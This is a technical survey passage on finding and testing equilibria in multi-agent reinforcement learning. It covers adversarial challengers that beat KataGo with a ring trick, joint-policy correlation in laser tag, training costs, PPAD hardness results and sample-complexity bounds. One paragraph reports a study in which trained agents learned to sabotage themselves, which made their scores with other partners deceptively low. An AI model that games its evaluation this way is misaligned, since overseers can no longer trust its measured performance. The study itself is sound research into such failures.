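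Playing a strategy against a strong player reveals less of its weakness than training an opponent against it. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 per game from the A2C player, about 30% of what a best response would have won.

In chess, the test failed to expose a beatable program. ABR beat the program after 50,000 training steps but found no way to beat it after 100,000 or more. Without search, the final network could not beat even the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, and with search it could not beat any level above the fifth. Timbers and colleagues believe that the ABR challenger, which started from random weights, never won and so had nothing to learn from.

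They suggest first training the challenger's network to predict the results of the program's games against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a curriculum instead. Their challenger first played against early, weak versions of the program. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training a challenger, for settings in which a player with a fixed policy does badly. This is fast, but a setting that is bad for the player is evidence of a profitable deviation only if an opponent can bring it about.

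To follow exploitability over a training run, *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) trains a new challenger from scratch against each of several checkpoints. A fall in measured exploitability can mean that the policies are getting better or that the challengers are failing more often. Giving the last few challengers much more training helps to tell which. It also helps to test the challenger first against a policy with an obvious weakness. ABR drew about 10% of its chess games against an opponent that moved at random, so its failure against better chess players is weak evidence that they are hard to exploit.

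### Policies that depend on their training partners

Players that learn together can come to rely on each other's habits. Lanctot and colleagues, who introduced PSRO, measure this with joint-policy correlation. They train several pairs of players, changing nothing but the random seed, and then let every player 1 play with every player 2. Let $\bar D$ be the average return of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ the average return of pairs from different runs. The proportional loss is

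$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

The tests used games in which two players move around a grid and see only the part near them. In laser tag, a player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In the gathering game, the players collect apples, and in the pathfinding game, both earn a point when both have reached their destinations. The table compares independent learners with players trained by the parallel version of PSRO against mixtures of earlier policies.

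| Game | Independent, same run | Independent, swapped | Loss | Mixtures, same run | Mixtures, swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 1% |
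| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | −1% |

For the medium map, the paper reports losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match its average returns, so the losses above are calculated from the returns.

The loss is largest where players see the least of the map. It is close to zero in the gathering and pathfinding games, presumably because players in those games do not need to coordinate. Training against mixtures removed most of the loss in laser tag, but it lowered the returns of pairs trained in the same run on two of the three maps.

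Like the swapping test on pricing algorithms, joint-policy correlation takes little compute but does not measure deviation gains. If every run of the fish war ended at the cooperative shares, swapping partners would change nothing and the loss would be zero, yet either country could gain 1.08 by deviating. In the plug example, by contrast, swapped partners can lose everything even though each pair was at an equilibrium. The scores can also mislead when training rewards pairs for doing badly with outsiders. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that players trained this way in a cooperative cooking game learned to sabotage themselves, which made their scores with other partners deceptively low.

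### Weak opponents that beat strong programs

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained challengers against frozen policies that simulated humanoid robots had learned by self-play in zero-sum contests. According to Wang and colleagues, a challenger in such environments can often win just by causing small changes in its opponent's movements. The robots played worse than humans would, so they might have been vulnerable because they lacked skill.

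Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained a challenger that could query KataGo's neural network but not read its weights. The challenger learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first challenger was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the challenger was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and repeated the attack.

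The second challenger instead lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring, which KataGo had evaluated as safe. Against the version with the passing fix, it won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95% confidence interval about 94% to 97%) when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move, enough for KataGo to play well above human level. Against the original version, it still won 72% of games when KataGo made ten million search steps per move.

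Both challengers lose to amateurs, even though they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts have learned to win with the ring trick, and it also works against several other top Go programs.

Self-play training does little to correct such a flaw if the program rarely encounters it. Suppose a kind of position comes up in one of every million self-play games, and the program always loses from it. Fixing the mistake would raise its self-play win rate by at most one in a million, far below the noise in its training signal. But an opponent that can steer every game into such a position would always win. Results against ordinary opponents barely reflect the mistake because ordinary play rarely reaches these positions, whereas exploitability depends on the states a worst-case opponent can reach.

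### Attempts to repair the Go programs

The known attack was easy to fix. From December 2022, KataGo's training started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions, and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original challenger. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then trained new challengers against this program and two other repairs.

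One defence trained KataGo and a challenger in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest frozen challenger, and then a challenger trained against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

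| Program | New challenger | Search steps per move by the program | Challenger wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last challenger of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
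| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The challenger's win rate depends heavily on KataGo's search budget. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, gives a win rate of only 27% for the second challenger in the table when KataGo makes 65,536 search steps. A win rate below 50% is not a profitable deviation, since a copy of KataGo would win half its games against the original. The wins still expose mistakes in KataGo's play, because the challengers otherwise play so badly. A challenger that played like KataGo until it could use the trick might do better than either a copy of KataGo or the current challengers.

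The nine rounds also show that one challenger's failure can make a program look more robust than it is. The programs from rounds 5, 6 and 8 looked fairly robust against the challengers trained to beat them. The challenger from round 9, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier programs, even when those programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier challengers had become stuck during training.

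In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones because it overlooks a rule against repeating earlier board positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule changes. The shape comes up fairly often in normal games, where the rule hardly ever matters, so the network has probably learned to ignore it. More search fixes this mistake more easily than the ring mistake, because the loss is only two or three moves away.

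Rings are harder to cover with examples because they vary in size, in the space inside them, in the state of the enclosed group and in much else, and these features combine. David Wu, KataGo's developer, expects any one challenger to find one or two weaknesses and exploit them without looking for the rest. In *David Wu on Building KataGo*, a 2026 interview on the website Go Magic, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

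### What more varied opponents have fixed

Training against more varied opponents reliably helps against the opponents in the training set and with unfamiliar partners of a similar kind, as in laser tag. It also increases the computation needed to find new attacks. The separately trained challenger in the table stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it was winning only 4% of games at 4,096 search steps, whereas the original ring challenger had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher search budgets.

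Ding froze policies from several training methods and trained a PPO challenger against each, with three seeds. The challenger eventually won more than half its games against every policy. Most policies from two-player methods, including PSRO and league training, which both use a population of opponents, were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks the program could train on. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks that take less compute, or using PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, which might find weaknesses like the ring during training. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is in use. A challenger could then no longer practise against a fixed target, but the program's policies at any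 one moment could still be far from an equilibrium.

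## Samples, computing time and worst-case limits

The computing time needed to find an equilibrium depends on the number of simulator steps in each training run, the number of runs (mostly for tuning), the number of rounds if the players train in turn, and the final check for profitable deviations. The first three multiply, so a method can need a great deal of computing time even if each run is short.

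### Adding up the four costs

| Study | Simulation per run | Runs | Rounds | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valcarcel Macua and colleagues, four transmitters | 1.6 million steps | 1, plus any tuning | 1 | Value of the potential only |
| Graf and colleagues, price auction | 15,000 steps | 1,690 for the learning rates alone | 1 | Comparison with the known equilibrium |
| Rudolph and colleagues, five games | 10 million steps | 5,250 for tuning, 1,750 for evaluation | 1 for most methods | Exact, 30 to 90 seconds |
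| Pieroth and colleagues, two-stage auctions | 400 million steps | 10 per setting | 1 | Grid search, two minutes |
| Pieroth and colleagues, four-stage auctions | 800 million steps | 10 per setting | 1 | Coarser grid search, five hours |
| Straka and colleagues, Generals.io (2026) | Seven days on four GPUs | 1, plus any tuning | 1 | 306 games against the two best humans |

The 2025 benchmark of Rudolph and colleagues used 70 billion simulator steps, three quarters of them for tuning. It took 345,000 processor hours, or about 18 milliseconds per step. Simulating a move on a nine-cell board takes far less time, so the neural networks presumably took most of it. An estimate of computing time based only on the simulator's speed can therefore be much too low. Checking all 7,000 final results once takes at most 175 hours on a 24-core machine, or about 1% of the training time.

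In the auctions, the check simulates more games than training does, up to 8.6 billion compared with 200 million in a two-stage run, but a graphics card simulates them quickly. The four-stage check used 16 grid points. With 64, as in the two-stage check, it would have taken about 53 days at the same speed.

In the largest games, testing a program by training a challenger against it can take more computing time than training the program itself. One challenger to the Go program KataGo used 1,401 GPU-days, about 50 times the 28 GPU-days used to train the Generals.io program, though the games and probably the hardware differ.

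Suppose someone wants to solve a two-player game with a simulator that takes a millisecond per step, and plans to try 50 configurations with three seeds each.

- **Training both players at once,** with 10 million steps per run, takes 1.5 billion steps, or 17 days on one processor.
- **Training best responses in turn,** with 100 rounds and a million steps per response, takes 30 billion steps, or 347 days.
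- **Checking the five best results,** with three new challengers per player and 10 million steps each, takes 300 million steps, or 3.5 days.

Tuning is the easiest place to save computing time. One can run all 50 configurations with one seed for a tenth of the planned length, and then run only the best five in full with three seeds. This takes as much computing as 20 full runs instead of 150. It may discard methods that start slowly, such as those that move their reference policy in stages.

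### Why some games are hard for every known method

More computing time does not always help, because no known algorithm is fast on every game. Theorists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Its defining problem, End of the Line, uses a graph of $2^n$ points in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given any point, two small programs compute the next and previous points. One known point has an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find any other point where a line starts or stops. Such a point must exist, because the graph is finite and the line from the known point cannot run back into itself. But with $n = 100$, the line may have about $10^{30}$ points, too many to follow one by one.

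PPAD is the class of search problems that one can translate into End of the Line. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

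Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-complete. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and not on how many steps have passed. The proof uses a map from policies to policies. Let $g_k(x,a)$ be what player $k$ would gain, starting from state $x$, by always choosing $a$ in that state, or zero if it would lose. The map changes the player's probabilities to

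$$\pi_k'(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid x) + g_k(x,a)}{1 + \sum_b g_k(x,b)}$$

A set of policies is an equilibrium exactly when this map leaves it unchanged. The map is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists.

Applying the map repeatedly does not always lead to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, each application multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by about 1.41, so the policies spiral away from it. The proof instead translates the search for a point that the map leaves unchanged into the End of the Line problem.

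Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, and many particular games are easy. But they mean that in a game without special structure, a run can fail without a bug or a bad setting. Checking whether strategies form an equilibrium is easier than finding one, at least when all players see the full state, so it is reasonable to run many seeds and check each result.

### How accurate a fast method can be

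Algorithms can aim for a less accurate equilibrium. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews such algorithms for games with a single decision and payoffs between 0 and 1. With two players, the best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee that no player can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating. With three players, the bound is 0.5. It rises with each additional player and approaches 1, which any set of policies satisfies.

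Their theorem suggests this is unavoidable. For every fixed accuracy below 1, finding an equilibrium of that accuracy takes roughly quasi-polynomial time for some number of players. A typical quasi-polynomial running time is $n^{\ln n}$, which is about $10^9$ for $n = 100$ and $10^{20}$ for $n = 1000$. The theorem assumes "ETH for PPAD", the hypothesis that End of the Line takes time close to exponential in the size of the two programs.

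The name comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about a different problem, 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to ETH, this takes time exponential in $n$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH with faster algorithms. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments and comes with a computer-checked proof.

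Results that assume ETH itself have lost that support. One example is a lower bound on the time needed to find an approximate equilibrium that also gives the players a high total payoff. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would solve 3-SAT in roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ time, which ETH ruled out.

The bound can probably rest on a weaker assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$. The new algorithms take $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

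The refutation of ETH does not refute ETH for PPAD. Deng, Li and colleagues note that the original form of ETH for PPAD already allows for savings as large as those of the new algorithms. The refutation also has no practical effect on solving games. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

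### Coarse correlated equilibria

A weaker target is the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal. A joint policy $\sigma$ gives probabilities for combinations of actions in each state. It is an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by ignoring the signal from the start:

$$\max_{\pi_k'} J_k(\pi_k', \sigma_{-k}) - J_k(\sigma) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } k$$

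A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players randomise independently.

In the plug example, the two manufacturers earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If a public coin toss decides between "both A" and "both B", each earns 1.5 on average. A manufacturer that ignores the coin while the other follows it earns 1 on average by always choosing A and 0.5 by always choosing B, so following the coin is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If each tosses its own coin instead, each earns 0.75 on average, and either could earn 1 by switching to always choosing A. The manufacturers therefore need the shared signal when they act as well as during training.

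In a game with a single decision, coarse correlated equilibria are easy to find by linear programming, because the conditions that define them are linear in the probabilities. If every player uses a learning algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, their average play also approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

In two-player zero-sum games, the weaker target is enough to find a Nash equilibrium. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be each player's own part of $\sigma$, and $J$ player 1's return. If neither player gains by deviating, then

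$$J(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) \le \max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\sigma_2) \le J(\sigma) \le \min_{\pi_2'} J(\sigma_1,\pi_2') \le J(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is too, and $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

The weaker target does not make general dynamic games easy if the policies have to be stationary. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy. Their hard games are turn-based, so only one player's action matters in each state and a shared signal has nothing to coordinate. Every coarse correlated equilibrium in these games therefore gives a Nash equilibrium, so finding the first is at least as hard as finding the second.

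That left open whether alternating control was the cause. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games where both players affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. For example, a landlord's and a tenant's monthly payoffs might depend on what both do, while only the landlord decides whether to repair the building.

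The problem remains PPAD-complete even with two actions per player. In the proof, each main state represents a value in a logic circuit. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, so it copies the controller. The controller's action determines the next state, and fixed rewards in the final states make the controller choose the value that the circuit requires. Any equilibrium therefore gives a solution of the circuit, and finding such a solution is PPAD-complete.

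Both papers prove hardness at a fixed accuracy unconditionally only when the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. When it only has to hold on average over the starting states, their proofs assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. According to Deng and colleagues' paper on approximate equilibria, OpenAI proved this conjecture in 2026. If that proof covers the form of the conjecture that the two papers use, the assumption is no longer needed.

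### Targets that remain tractable

For two-player zero-sum games, Shapley's original method estimates the value of every state, solves a small matrix game in each one, and repeats with the new values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes reduce it at least a hundredfold.

**Correlated policies that depend on time.** Working backwards from the last step finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in a game of fixed length. Linear programming gives an equilibrium of a one-decision game in each state at the last step. The equilibrium values then enter the payoffs of the step before, and the process repeats back to the first step. The method also works for discounted games, because they can be cut off after about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps. This is 46 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where 1 is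 the largest possible return.

This method does not give a stationary policy, because it may pick different equilibria for the same state at steps 10 and 11. A stationary policy is hard to find because it has to be an equilibrium given future values that the policy itself produces. A network needs the step number as an input to represent the time-dependent solution.

Farina and colleagues point out that in games with a single controller, learning algorithms can efficiently find an equilibrium in which a random draw at the start assigns each player a complete stationary policy. Unlike a stationary joint policy, this draw can coordinate behaviour across states.

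*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) proves that computing a correlated equilibrium is also PPAD-hard under a stricter definition, in which no player can gain by deviating after seeing the full policy the signal assigns to it.

### How many samples learning takes

A learner that doesn't know the rules must also play enough to estimate them. Theorists usually count this play in episodes, or complete plays of $H$ steps, for games with $S$ states and rewards between 0 and 1.

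The obvious approach is to estimate the result of every combination of actions in every state. If player $k$ has $A_k$ actions, $N$ players have $A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_N$ combinations in each state. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations, and each additional player with ten actions multiplies that number by ten.

*V-Learning* (2021) avoids this product. Each player stores only an estimate $V_k$ of its future reward from each state at each step, together with probabilities for its own actions. At every step, each player does the following.

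1. It draws an action from its current probabilities.
2. It observes its own reward $r_k$ and the next state $x'$, and moves its estimate for the current state towards $r_k + V_k(x')$ plus a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate.
3. It adjusts the probability of the chosen action, using a learning rule designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily.

The rule in step 3 accounts for the other players learning too. All the players learn from the same episodes, so the number of episodes needed depends on the player with the most actions. If that player has $A$ actions, V-learning finds an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium in about $H^5 S A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. To play this equilibrium, the players use a shared random number at each step to pick an earlier visit to the current state, and each player uses the action probabilities they had at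 that visit.

In a numerical example, the stock in the fish war has 100 levels, each country's share has 10, and the game lasts ten years. The yearly rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 10, and the target is $\varepsilon = 1$. In the middle column of the table, the number of joint actions replaces $A$ in the bound.

| Countries | Episodes, if the bound has the product | Episodes, V-learning |
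|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^9$ | $10^8$ |
| 5 | $10^{12}$ | $10^8$ |
| 10 | $10^{17}$ | $10^8$ |

With a simulator that takes a microsecond per step, V-learning's $10^8$ episodes take 17 minutes. Simulating the five-country figure in the middle column would take 116 days, and the ten-country figure about 32,000 years. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 multiplies every entry by 100.

A method could conceivably need fewer episodes than V-learning. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) derives a lower limit for two players by giving one of them a single action. This turns the game into a single-player problem, which needs about $H^3 S A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $10^6$ in the example.

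Stricter targets require more episodes. If the policy may depend only on the state and the step, without replaying earlier visits, the best bound that *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) reports is $H^6 S^2 A/\varepsilon^2$, or $10^{11}$ episodes in the example. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) reports that the best bound then known for Nash equilibria of general games grew with the product of the action counts. It also shows that potential games are much easier, with a method that needs about $\Phi_{\max} H^3 S \sum_k A_k/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, where $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential and is at most $HN$. For a potential game with five players and the same table sizes, this method would find a Nash equilibrium in at most about $2.5 \times 10^8$ episodes, close to V-learning's figure.

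### Learners that see only their own rewards

V-learning's players need shared random numbers to play the policies it produces. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) study what players can achieve without communication or shared randomness during training. The policies from all $T$ episodes of their algorithm together form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is played by drawing one episode's policies at random. The error falls as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$.

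This rate is reasonably fast only for short games. Halving the error takes 2.5 times as many episodes if the game has one step, 40 times as many if it has five, and about 1,300 times as many if it has ten. The rate assumes that after each episode every player learns the exact value of each of its own actions. If players see only their own play, the rate depends similarly on the game's length $H$, and the result also requires assuming that they can reach the relevant states.

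For discounted games, cutting off the distant future gives a quasi-polynomial bound. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, if the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD holds, no polynomial-time algorithm finds mixtures of this kind with high accuracy in every game. This limit doesn't apply to V-learning, because its players make a new shared random draw at every step when they play the learned policy.

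Two-player zero-sum games allow a better rate, as in the October 2026 algorithm by Zhang. Its full bound on the sum of the two deviation gains after $t$ steps is about

$$\frac{(A+B)(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\, t^{1/4}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions and $L$ bounds the expected time to get from any state to any other. With three actions each, $L = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the expression is $2284/t^{1/4}$. The sum of the gains can never exceed 10, and bringing the bound down to 1 takes about 27 trillion steps, even if the constant that the formula omits is 1. At a microsecond per step that is 315 days.

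### From tables to neural networks

These bounds hold for every game with the given table sizes, including games designed to be difficult, so they can be far too pessimistic for a particular game. In the fish war with constant shares, six exact gradient updates got close to the equilibrium because each country had to find only one number, instead of a table entry for every stock level and year.

Neural networks gain in a similar way by applying what they learn in one state to others like it. In the largest game of the 2025 benchmark, PPO reached low exploitability even though a training run could visit at most about 37% of the information states. A method that learns each state separately would learn nothing about the rest.

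There is no theorem for how much a given network generalises in a given game, so the bounds cannot be used to set a step budget for PPO or MADDPG. They are more useful for comparing designs. For example, a critic that takes every player's action as input must learn a function whose table would grow with the product of the action counts, while a critic that takes only the state as input avoids that growth. The difference may not matter with two or three players, but with ten it can determine whether training is feasible. To set the budget, one can train for $n$, $2n$ and $4n$ steps, measure the largest deviation gain each time, and stop when doubling the steps no longer reduces it.
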